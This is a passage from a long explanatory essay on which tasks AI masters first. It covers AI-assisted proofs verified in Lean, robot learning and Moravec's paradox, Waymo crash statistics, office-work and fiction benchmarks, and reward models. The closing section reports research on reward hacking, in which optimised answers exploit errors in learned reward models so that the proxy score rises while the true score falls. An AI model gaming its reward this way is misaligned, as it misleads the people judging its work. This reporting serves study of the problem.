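In the same week, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved blow-up for several related equations, including the Euler equations for a fluid without friction, when a smooth outside force acts on the flow. Tao (2026) explains that their approach builds up a flow by repeatedly adding small, rapid waves that the slower parts of the flow then amplify. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach, and AI contributed significantly to the new arguments. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Buckmaster held back a further result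 because Lean hadn't verified it yet, and that mathematicians had started using Lean as a time-stamp to claim theorems before writing them up.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster followed with a proof that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up with no outside force. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes this as stronger than OpenAI's result. Tao (2026) outlines the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge and Buckmaster computed a flow that almost satisfies the equations and blows up, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. A computer can measure how far each candidate flow is from satisfying the equations, so the search can reward partial progress. Lean then confirmed the complete argument.

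Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the same day. Alpöge had planned to adapt a method that had worked for a simpler related problem, and Claude supplied many of the later ideas. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta* report that describes months of repeated work under expert guidance. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean code, which is about 17 million lines long.

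The verdict took a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they established:

1. Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
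4. The proof is valid. Lean's own kernel and several other checkers accepted an exported copy, which couldn't contain any malicious code.

*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which an independent kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems the result depends on.

The form of a proof greatly affects how hard it is to check. Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general version of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Alpöge's proof covers the same version. Volunteers certified 17 million lines of Lean in a day, whereas an expert had been reading Masullo's draft for months, according to Torres, without a public verdict. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had used AI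 models to find problems in it. That speed suggests that AI is also making prose proofs easier to check, at least when the aim is to find a mistake.

OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture two weeks later. The conjecture is that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases or corners. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted six papers dated 4 December, along with a Lean proof that one space is a counterexample. The papers also conclude that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

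OpenAI reached the result in two ways. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that one argument uses monopoles and has a Lean proof, while the other uses Khovanov homology, a theory of knots and links, and has no Lean proof. Morrison, who helped develop the ideas behind the second argument, jokes that it may be nonsense and invites people to use their own AI systems to formalise it.

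| Result | Readable proof at release | Part that a formal checker played |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up (OpenAI, September) | yes | a Lean proof came with it, but may follow a different argument |
| Blow-up without outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster, November) | readable but rough | confirmed the result |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | none | confirmed the result, and the only form in which the full proof was public |
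| Exotic sphere by monopoles (OpenAI, December) | yes | confirmed one counterexample |
| Exotic spheres by Khovanov homology (OpenAI, December) | yes | none so far |

As far as is publicly known, none of these came from a search like AlphaProof's, in which Lean checked every step. Lean probably helped correct the Riemann proof as well as confirm it, since the argument was too long for anyone to correct by reading. Practice on formal proofs may also have helped indirectly, as it may have with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the companies haven't published how they trained the models.

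### From contest problems to research

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came only 28 months after AlphaProof's silver medal. Until recently, it was reasonable to expect AI to do much better at contests than at research, because a contest problem has a known solution that fits on a few pages and uses school mathematics, while nobody knows in advance whether an open conjecture is true, how long its proof is or whether the necessary theory exists. Lean could check both kinds of proof throughout those 28 months, so easier checking can't explain the change. Better models can explain it, as can the effort that companies put into famous problems.

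Many less famous results support the same conclusion. According to Torres's summary, *Quanta* reported that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a partial catalogue, includes a proof that five colours aren't enough to colour the plane if no two points exactly one unit apart may share a colour. Not all of the results have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that some of the others "could have issues". Torres adds that, as of mid-November, nobody had run the strictest checks on many of them. A model was evidently able to produce these papers without a formal check, but readers are less sure which of them to believe without one.

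Research is still less predictable than a contest. OpenAI's system failed on most of the problems in its October project, and the Riemann proof took an expert months, while most of the October papers took one prompt. But success and effort now vary as much among research problems as between research and contests.

### What remains hard to check

Lean can't determine whether a formal statement means what people intended. Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithful translation from ordinary language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can do in every case. Their theorem concerns translation in general, so it doesn't prevent experts from checking a particular statement. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because it fits on a line and specialists had approved it before the proof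 existed. A new theory with hundreds of new definitions would take much longer to check.

The kernel also doesn't measure whether a theorem is worth proving. It would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the same way as a proof of `a + b = b + a`. De Toffoli and Duede ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people think chess and Go have been. The comparison is imperfect because the rules of chess define winning, while mathematics has no rule for which questions, definitions or theories are good.

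Evidence that a definition is useful usually arrives slowly. In 2022 Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich published a new way to tell four-dimensional spaces apart, based on what mathematicians now call lasagna modules. No program could have judged then how useful this definition would be. Its usefulness became clear in December 2026, when OpenAI's model used it in the second disproof of the Poincaré conjecture. A system that learned to invent definitions from this kind of feedback would receive each reward only after years.

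A faster substitute would be to measure how much a definition or idea shortens existing proofs. According to Rubinstein, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to about 76,000 within five days. Length has all five of Wei's properties, since a computer can count lines instantly and use the count to rank imperfect attempts. But a shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer, and the team also released a 300,000-line version meant to be easier to read. Rubinstein's own explanation for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on 13 hypotheses it didn't prove.

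## Robots, driving and Moravec's paradox

In the autumn when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, robots still failed at most everyday jobs, such as opening drawers and stacking cups. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this kind of contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

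Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for something like a billion years, so these skills are highly refined and feel effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It seems difficult because people are still bad at it, and it may be fairly simple for a machine.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, gives a modern version of Moravec's argument. The human genome has room for about 400 megabytes of information, while the connections in a brain amount to about 100 terabytes. Evolution can therefore only have shaped the brain's general design and its way of learning, not the connections themselves. Leading AI systems already train with roughly as much computing as a brain performs in 30 years, or more, and with far more data. Where they still do worse than people, the brain must therefore have a better way of learning.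 Erdil expects this mainly for skills that evolved long ago and that natural selection strongly rewarded.

Erdil also suggests a way to recognise such skills. People differ little in abilities that evolution has refined, so if top performers are far better than typical ones with equal training, AI will probably take over the task early. By this measure, AI should take over chess long before plumbing.

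### Where the two theories disagree

The verifier's law predicts much the same order for many tasks, but not for all of them.

| Task | Moravec's paradox, in Erdil's version | Verifier's law |
|---|---|---|
| winning at chess | early | early |
| writing software | early | early |
| folding laundry | late | later than chess, since someone has to look at the result |
| picking up a cup | late | early |
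| writing a novel | early | late |

Many robotics tasks, such as picking up a cup, are easy for people to do and easy to check, so robotics is a good place to test the two theories against each other.

A 2018 experiment came close to the cup example. Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google gave seven robot arms bins full of objects and let them practise. A program judged each attempt by comparing camera images, and the arm then dropped the object back into the bin. After about 580,000 attempts, the arms succeeded 96% of the time at picking up objects they had never handled. Grasping is an ancient skill, but robots became good at this version of it once they could try, check and reset without help. This supports the verifier's law, or at least Karpathy's version, which also requires attempts to be quick and easy to reset.

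### Practising with laundry and coffee

Success at longer jobs is nearly as easy to define. *π0.7* (2026), which presents a general-purpose robot model, counts a box as a success if the robot folds it correctly without major damage. A shirt counts if the robot folds it and stacks it properly. But someone has to unfold the shirt before the robot can try again.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how the company Physical Intelligence trained robots on such jobs. The robots run on a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. It first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and then practised:

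1. Robots attempt the task, and in some attempts a person takes over to correct a mistake. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. A program turns the label into a score. Every time step costs one point, and a failure costs a large extra penalty, so a quick success scores best.
3. A second network learns to forecast the rest of the score from the camera images. For a successful attempt, this amounts to the time left until the robot finishes.
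4. The forecasts are used to mark each movement as good or bad. The robot's model trains on both kinds, with the mark as an extra input, and when it works it always gets the mark for "good".

Suppose the second network predicts that a robot needs 40 more seconds, then predicts 30 after a five-second movement. The movement cut the predicted time by ten seconds and took five, so its value is +5. This turns a single result at the end into a score for every movement, much as AlphaZero's forecasts did for moves in chess.

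In one experiment, the robots had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position that often led to mistakes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, they succeeded 97% of the time. On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, practice roughly halved the failure rate and more than doubled successes per hour.

Each attempt had a 200-second limit, so all 1,200 took at most 67 robot-hours. At that pace, one robot would need about 280 years to fold as many shirts as AlphaZero played games of chess, and its motors and grippers would wear out long before then. Physical Intelligence's robots needed so few attempts because they had already learned to fold fairly well by imitation.

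Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people still had to label the attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. An automatic judge would remove only the need for people to label the attempts.

### Walking in a simulator

Legged robots mostly avoid these problems by learning to walk in simulators. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA simulated thousands of copies of a four-legged robot at once on a single graphics processor. The robot learned to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about 20, and what it learned also worked on the real robot. Developers usually vary the friction, weights and pushes in the simulator so that the robot learns to cope with differences between the simulation and reality.

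A simulator also makes checking easier. It records the robot's exact speed, tilt and footing at every moment, so a program can give partial credit for each step. As with games, this makes it hard to tell how much of the success came from fast attempts and how much from detailed feedback.

Cloth is much harder to simulate than a rigid object. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a cup, but a shirt modelled as 10,000 linked points needs 30,000, and the cloth presses and rubs against itself in every fold. Stiffness and friction also differ from shirt to shirt. For a fragile object, the simulator would have to predict when it will crack. A robot that has practised in an inaccurate simulation of cloth or glass may learn movements that fail on the real thing.

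Anyone can see whether a robot has fallen over or whether a shirt is in a heap, so robots' faster progress at walking than at folding is probably due more to the simulators than to the checks. This difference also fits poorly with Moravec's argument that older skills are harder to automate, since walking is hundreds of millions of years old and people have folded clothes for a few thousand at most, yet robots learned to walk first. Moravec's defenders can answer that folding depends on hands and eyes that also took a long time to evolve, and that robots still move less nimbly than most animals.

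Softness is only one source of difficulty. In the *RoboChallenge* (2025) tests, the best model placed shoes on a rack in 90% of attempts and folded a dishcloth in 20%. But it also plugged in a network cable in only 20% of attempts and never succeeded in arranging a set of paper cups.

Kyle Vedder, a robotics researcher, still expects simulators to become central. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he predicts that robotics will develop as language models did, through imitation on a huge scale and then reinforcement learning, in this case in simulation. Training robots to do laundry this way would require much better simulated cloth.

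### Data for robots

Language models could start with text that people had already written. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of good, accessible text, and notes that robotics has no comparable public stock. Robot data usually comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the movements and camera images. Every hour of teleoperation occupies a robot and an operator. The operator often can't feel what the robot touches, which makes delicate work clumsy, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

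The robotics company Generalist found a cheaper way to collect training data by putting recording devices on people's hands. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. The successor, GEN-1, followed in April 2026 and was trained on over half a million hours. Generalist tested both models on the same tasks as a version of GEN-0 that had no pretraining and compared the results.

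| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% between the first two columns came from pretraining data, because the model design and the tasks were the same, and a packed phone is equally easy to recognise in both cases. The further rise to 99% is harder to attribute, because GEN-1 also had more computing, better algorithms and some reinforcement learning. GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data for each task. Generalist chose which tasks to show, and says that others it tried fell short of 99%.

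GEN-0's error in predicting the next movement fell steadily as the data grew, following a power law:

error = (*D*₀ / *D*)^α

Here *D* is the amount of pretraining data, and *D*₀ and α are constants that depend on the task. If α were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would cut the error by 7%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data. A model can also predict movements well and still fail to finish the job, though Generalist found that success rates on real robots rose with the data too.

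In robot training data, variety matters more than repetition. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that success with new objects and in new places followed a power law in the number of objects and places used for training. Adding demonstrations with the same objects and places showed no such pattern. Extrapolating from six data points, the researchers estimated that a robot would need training on 1,191 combinations of place and object to position a computer mouse almost perfectly. *Teach and Grow* (2026), which surveys later work, also finds that diversity is often worth more than repetition. Variety may help less with fine precision, which *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats as a separate problem that depends on how precise the recorded movements are.

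A robot trained on enough varied data may need very little practice at a new task. In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reported that a newer model succeeded in 59% of attempts after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Brief training on five minutes of data raised the success rate to 83%. The ten tasks were short and simple, such as opening a jar. The robot learned by imitation, without feedback on its own attempts, so this progress fits the data explanation better than the verifier's law.

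The amounts of data also partly support Erdil. A child has been awake for roughly 4,000 hours by its first birthday, less than a hundredth of the hours recorded for GEN-1. One-year-olds can't pack phones, but children learn to grasp, crawl and explore from very little experience.

### Robots in unfamiliar places

Near-perfect scores at a practised task are weak evidence of how a robot would do in someone else's kitchen. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September and October 2026 with 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. At each site, an evaluator made up a task with whatever objects were there and had two anonymous AI systems try it, one after the other, on the same robot.

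The researchers sorted the tasks into six categories, such as picking and placing, opening and closing, and handling soft objects. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category. Robots succeeded in 30.7% of attempts at tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 for difficulty on a ten-point scale, and in 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10. The evaluation didn't include Generalist's models.

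In a second test, the robot models first trained on 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site. An open model from Physical Intelligence then succeeded in 84% of trials on one type of robot arm and 94% on a pair of arms. It dropped a towel into a basket in 24 of 25 trials, so robots can handle soft objects when they don't have to fold them. On a humanoid robot, no model completed any of the five tasks, and the best average score, including partial credit, was 23%.

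A person watched both tests and could see whether the drawer was open, so the results were equally easy to check. Ease of checking can't explain why the same kinds of model did so much better after 100 demonstrations at the test site, but the data from that site can.

The project employed up to 30 full-time operators to run trials, reset scenes and judge results. Some failures were also risky, whereas a language model can write faulty programs without breaking anything. For safety reasons, Nguyen and colleagues stopped one model's trials with a drawer after a single attempt and another's with a microwave oven after nine.

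The most surprising competitors were general AI models that nobody had adapted to the tasks. Two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, made more progress than the specialised robot models they faced, by 12 and 11 percentage points on average, but a third, Grok 4.7, did worse than its specialised rivals. If abstract reasoning and physical skill were as separate as Moravec thought, models best known for their reasoning should have lost easily. Reasoning therefore helps with physical tasks, but the models' low success rates show that it is not enough on its own.

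### Driving and the rarity of crashes

Driving is a different kind of test because failures are usually obvious but rare. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. In September 2026 it reported on over 270 million driverless miles in five of its service areas, through the end of June. Its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

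These figures imply that the cars had about 185 crashes with injuries, or one every 1.5 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 1,026. Serious injuries are much rarer. EVwire reports that, by Waymo's count, its cars had 45 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the 220 million miles up to March, a reduction of 94%. That works out at about three crashes, compared with an expected 48.

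Serious crashes are so rare that checking a new version of the software takes a long time. If serious crashes happen once in *m* miles on average, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*n*/*m*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3*m*. Human drivers have about one serious crash per 4.6 million miles, so a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without one before its developers could be 95% confident that it was safer than people. Waymo reports that its fleet drives 4 million miles a week, so the whole fleet could do this in under a month. Showing that the new version matched the old one's record of three crashes in 220 million miles would take about a year.

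Even counting crashes takes some judgement. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, examined 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' automated cars and judged that only 22% were serious enough to report to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The institute worked independently of Waymo, so its findings are useful support for the company's own analysis.

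Besides crashes, developers of self-driving cars use near misses, moments when a safety driver takes over, recordings of human driving and billions of simulated miles. These provide quicker but less reliable evidence than crashes of how often a car would hurt someone. Waymo couldn't have learned to drive from crashes alone. It also had wealthy backers who could wait, and it began tests on public roads more than 15 years ago.

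Driving doesn't help much in choosing between the two theories. Moravec's defenders would expect it to come late because it depends on vision and quick reactions, and the verifier's law predicts the same because safety takes a long time to establish. Tesla's long doubling time fits both. Waymo's record is evidence against the strongest version of the law, which holds that AI can't make much progress without easy checking, though simulators provided much of the easy checking that wasn't possible on roads.

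### Narayanan's critique

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that nobody had tested the paradox. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, so they leave out tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and mostly leave out tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs.

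Suppose, for example, that there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. If researchers ignore the 100 that are easy for both and the 100 that are hard for both, every remaining task fits the paradox, even though difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated across all 400.

Computer vision is Narayanan's main counterexample to Moravec's paradox. People used to cite it as proof of the paradox, until AI's ability to recognise objects improved sharply around 2012. The ideas behind that advance mostly dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but they required faster processors. Narayanan warns that robotics could change just as suddenly.

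Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is easy for machines. Programs of the 1970s could plan how to stack blocks, but only in tiny worlds with complete rules. In open-ended fields, AI may be limited by a lack of verifiers, as in law, or a lack of knowledge, as in medicine, where reasoning can't make up for what hasn't been discovered. Events since January fit the point about verifiers fairly well, because the year's greatest successes in reasoning came in mathematics, where proofs can be checked exactly.

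One reply from Moravec's defenders is that the paradox is about the order in which AI gains abilities, and vision did come late. Deep Blue's chess victory came about 15 years before AI became good at recognising everyday objects, and the later advance needed far more computing as well as ImageNet, a huge set of labelled photographs. Generalist also found that its own models with a billion adjustable numbers stopped improving as the data grew, while those with six or seven billion kept learning. Researchers had seen language models stall in this way only at a much smaller size, around ten million. The company takes this as a sign that physical skill requires more computation than abstract reasoning, but the comparison is loose because the two kinds of model learned from very different data.

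The selection argument also applies to the verifier's law, because researchers seldom measure AI on tasks that are hard to judge. AI might have become much better at consoling the bereaved, for example, without any benchmark showing it. Researchers could miss that exception to the law, whereas they do notice when AI fails at easily checked tasks such as factoring or NetHack. The available evidence may therefore make the law look stronger than it is.

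But the law is easier to test than the paradox, because researchers can change how a task is checked without changing the task, as they did when they let GPT-5.4 run its Brainfuck programs freely. Nobody can change how long ago a skill evolved, so the best test of the paradox is whether it predicts progress in advance.

In December 2024, Erdil forecast that AI would advance in software and the abstract parts of mathematics before plumbing, car repair and surgery, and progress has followed that order in the two years since. The verifier's law implies mostly the same order. Erdil also forecast that AI would write novels and take over much of senior management before it could do a plumber's job. That forecast is more telling, because a novel or a business decision is far harder to judge than a leaking pipe.

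## Writing, translation and office work

No program can reliably check whether a legal memo, a nursing plan or a short story is good. A qualified person has to read it, and another may disagree. AI has still improved at this kind of work. This is consistent with the verifier's law if progress was slower than in programming and mathematics, or if developers found a quick, inexpensive substitute for the qualified reader.

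### Office tasks rated by workers

The broadest evidence comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study by MIT FutureTech, which studies the economics of computing. The researchers collected 60,845 ratings of AI answers, covering 6,648 tasks from a US government database of occupations. GPT-5 wrote short, realistic examples of the tasks, and five of 41 models answered each example in text. A worker with experience in the occupation then rated the five answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements, so a manager would accept it without edits. An 8 means it is as good as an average employee's work, and a 9 means it is better.

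On tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours, the best models available in the second quarter of 2024 scored at least 7 about 60% of the time, and the best available in the third quarter of 2025 did so over 70% of the time. The workers only started rating in September 2025, so they didn't judge the older models by an earlier year's standards.

Mertens and colleagues call this progress a "rising tide" because newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. Success rates were only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. In a "crashing wave", success drops steeply with length, so each new model suddenly masters tasks that the previous one nearly always failed. METR's software results look more like a crashing wave. When Mertens and colleagues fitted their curve to METR's data, the slope was four times as steep.

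When an office task doubles in length, models' success rate falls by only about two percentage points, so a gain of two points counts as a doubling of the task length they can handle at a given success rate. That length doubled every 2.7 months, which makes progress look faster than in software. If the success rate fell four times as steeply with length, the same improvement would give a doubling time of about 11 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate itself.

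Office work advanced more slowly than software by that measure. On METR's usual curve, a software task with a 60% success rate in mid-2024 would have reached 84% after 15 months if time horizons doubled every seven months, and 93% if they doubled every four. This fits the version of the law that concerns speed. Some of the difference may come from the workers who judged the answers, though. If they reject one good answer in five as a matter of taste, a perfect model scores only 80%, and a rise in good answers from 75% to 90% lifts the score only from 60% to 72%.

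The averages for different kinds of work fit the law less well. These figures combine all 41 models.

| Kind of work | Answers usable without edits | Average time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Education and libraries | 61.0% | 7.5 hours |
| Arts, design, entertainment and media | 57.4% | 14.1 hours |
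| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

The repair tasks cover only the written part of the job, such as drafting instructions, which explains how they can rank first. Computing ranks near the bottom, although software is easy to test. Its tasks were longer, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words, so much of what makes programming easy to check was missing. Newer models also improved by roughly similar amounts in most kinds of work, whereas under the law we would expect computing to improve faster.

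"Minimally sufficient" is a low standard. Across all models, 60% of answers met it, but only 49.7% matched an average worker and 27% did better. It is also a poor measure of reliability. The best models could reach 80% success only on tasks that took people up to about five minutes. An employer who accepts a 70% success rate still needs someone to find the 30% of answers that fail, which brings back much of the work of checking.

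The workers judged how an answer looked, not what happened when someone used it, and a marketing plan that reads well may still sell nothing. The examples also contained all the necessary information and left out work that depends on conversations or opening files. In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray reports Mertens's warning that a success rate isn't the share of tasks that companies can or should automate today.

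### Scores on GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses larger pieces of work and a more demanding comparison. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or designing a machine part. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied their own solutions. A typical task took them seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the AI's work with the human's, without knowing which was which.

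Each comparison took an expert over an hour. For the published results, OpenAI collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all. Scoring one model took about a year of full-time expert work, while a program can test thousands of pieces of code for a few dollars. Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. A model that OpenAI trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time.

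Even so, the scores rose quickly. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the AI's work was at least as good as the human's. The first figure comes from BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, the second from CoinGeek, and the last two from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

| Model | Reported in | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2025 | 13.7% |
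| GPT-5 | September 2025 | 38.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

Models also improved over the same period on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems with exact answers. GPT-5 solved 26.3% of the problems in the three easier tiers, and GPT-5.5 solved 51.7%. The ratio of successes to failures tripled on FrontierMath and rose about ninefold on GDPval. Taken at face value, these results show that models improved faster on GDPval, where experts spend an hour judging each comparison, than on FrontierMath, where a program can mark the answers.

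Gains on FrontierMath and GDPval are hard to compare for several reasons. FrontierMath marks each answer right or wrong, while GDPval judges a model's work against a professional's. If most of GPT-5's work was only slightly worse than the professionals', a modest improvement could turn many narrow losses into wins. Revising a benchmark can also change a model's score. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 85.3% on a revised version of FrontierMath, which differs from the same model's score on the earlier version. Finally, OpenAI published the 220 GDPval tasks in September 2025, so developers have been able to use them to improve their models.

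Appearance may also affect the grades. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on slides, spreadsheets and other formatted files, while GPT-5 did better on plain text and made fewer mistakes following instructions. A busy grader can see a clumsy layout at once but may miss a wrong figure.

GDPval also offers some support for the law. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that experts usually preferred the work of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to the human's in software development, but not in every occupation. GDPval, which let models use tools and hand in files, showed the programming advantage that the MIT study did not.

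The newest scores no longer compare AI with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* pits models against one another and gives each an Elo rating, the system used in chess. A model rated *g* points above another should win a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*/400)).

In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points. The reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, is fixed at 1600, so Opus 5.5 should beat it about 82% of the time. Ratings like these have no ceiling, which makes them useful for tracking progress, but they can't measure how much better the leading models are than a professional, if at all.

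### Blind tests of fiction

Taste and the reader's opinion of the author matter more in fiction than in office work. *Lit bots beware*, from the University of Michigan, describes experiments in which telling readers that AI had written a text lowered their ratings of it by 6.2% on average. The useful studies therefore don't tell readers who wrote each text.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. AI models did the same, first from a prompt with examples. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 blind choices between human and AI passages. The published odds ratios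 for writing quality convert to roughly the following percentages.

| Readers | Chose the prompted AI | Chose the fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| general readers | 57% | 70% |

The two groups disagreed about prompted AI, and the general readers also disagreed among themselves. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement about quality was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among the general readers. The general readers' overall preference for AI is therefore an average of very different tastes.

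*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a later paper from the same team, reports a similar reversal with 28 expert and 131 lay judges. Experts preferred the human passage to the prompted AI's in 82.7% of cases, but preferred the fine-tuned AI's passage to the human one in 62%. The study used the same kind of writers and the same task, so it isn't an independent replication. The judges' explanations help account for their disagreement. Lay judges mostly wrote about flow and clarity, while experts wrote about narrative voice, imagery and how sentences served the meaning. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a similar division in data on 1,471 stories and 101 readers.

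In fine-tuning, the model learns to predict an author's existing sentences, and nobody scores its attempts. The jump among trained writers from 27% to 58% is therefore evidence for the data explanation over the verifier's law. But the quantity of data mattered surprisingly little, since imitations were no better for authors with more published text. The median cost was $81 per author.

Another widely reported study, by Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University and colleagues, had many more readers but very few stories. According to 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), 1,682 people read from a set of three human stories and three AI versions of them. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that readers had trouble telling the two apart and often rated the AI versions higher. Adding more readers wouldn't show whether the result holds for other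 stories. The AI also started from plots that people had invented.

None of this tests Erdil's forecast about novels. Judges can assess style from a 450-word passage, but not whether a plot holds together for 300 pages. Blind tests of full-length books would take far longer, because a judge needs many hours to read each one.

### Rewards without an exact check

Developers who want to train a model on such work need a reward for every attempt, and they can't ask an expert each time. One solution is to learn a score from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* so that

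chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If answer A scores two points higher than answer B, people should prefer A about 88% of the time. The reward model can then score millions of new answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

This works well up to a point. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model in this way to summarise Reddit posts. In 61% of comparisons, people preferred its summaries to the ones the posters had written. For a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. The human comparisons are stored labels, like the experts' marks on DeepSeek's proofs. If they count as a cheap check, the law covers any task on which people can give opinions.

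A reward model can also be wrong, and training finds its mistakes. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured this with one large reward model standing in for human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, then selected or trained answers to please the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising. The large model's score rose at first and then fell, because the answers were exploiting errors in the smaller models. When the researchers simply picked the best of many answers, the true score followed

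true score = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the true score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5 and is back to zero when *d* is 5. Larger reward models and more comparisons postponed the decline.

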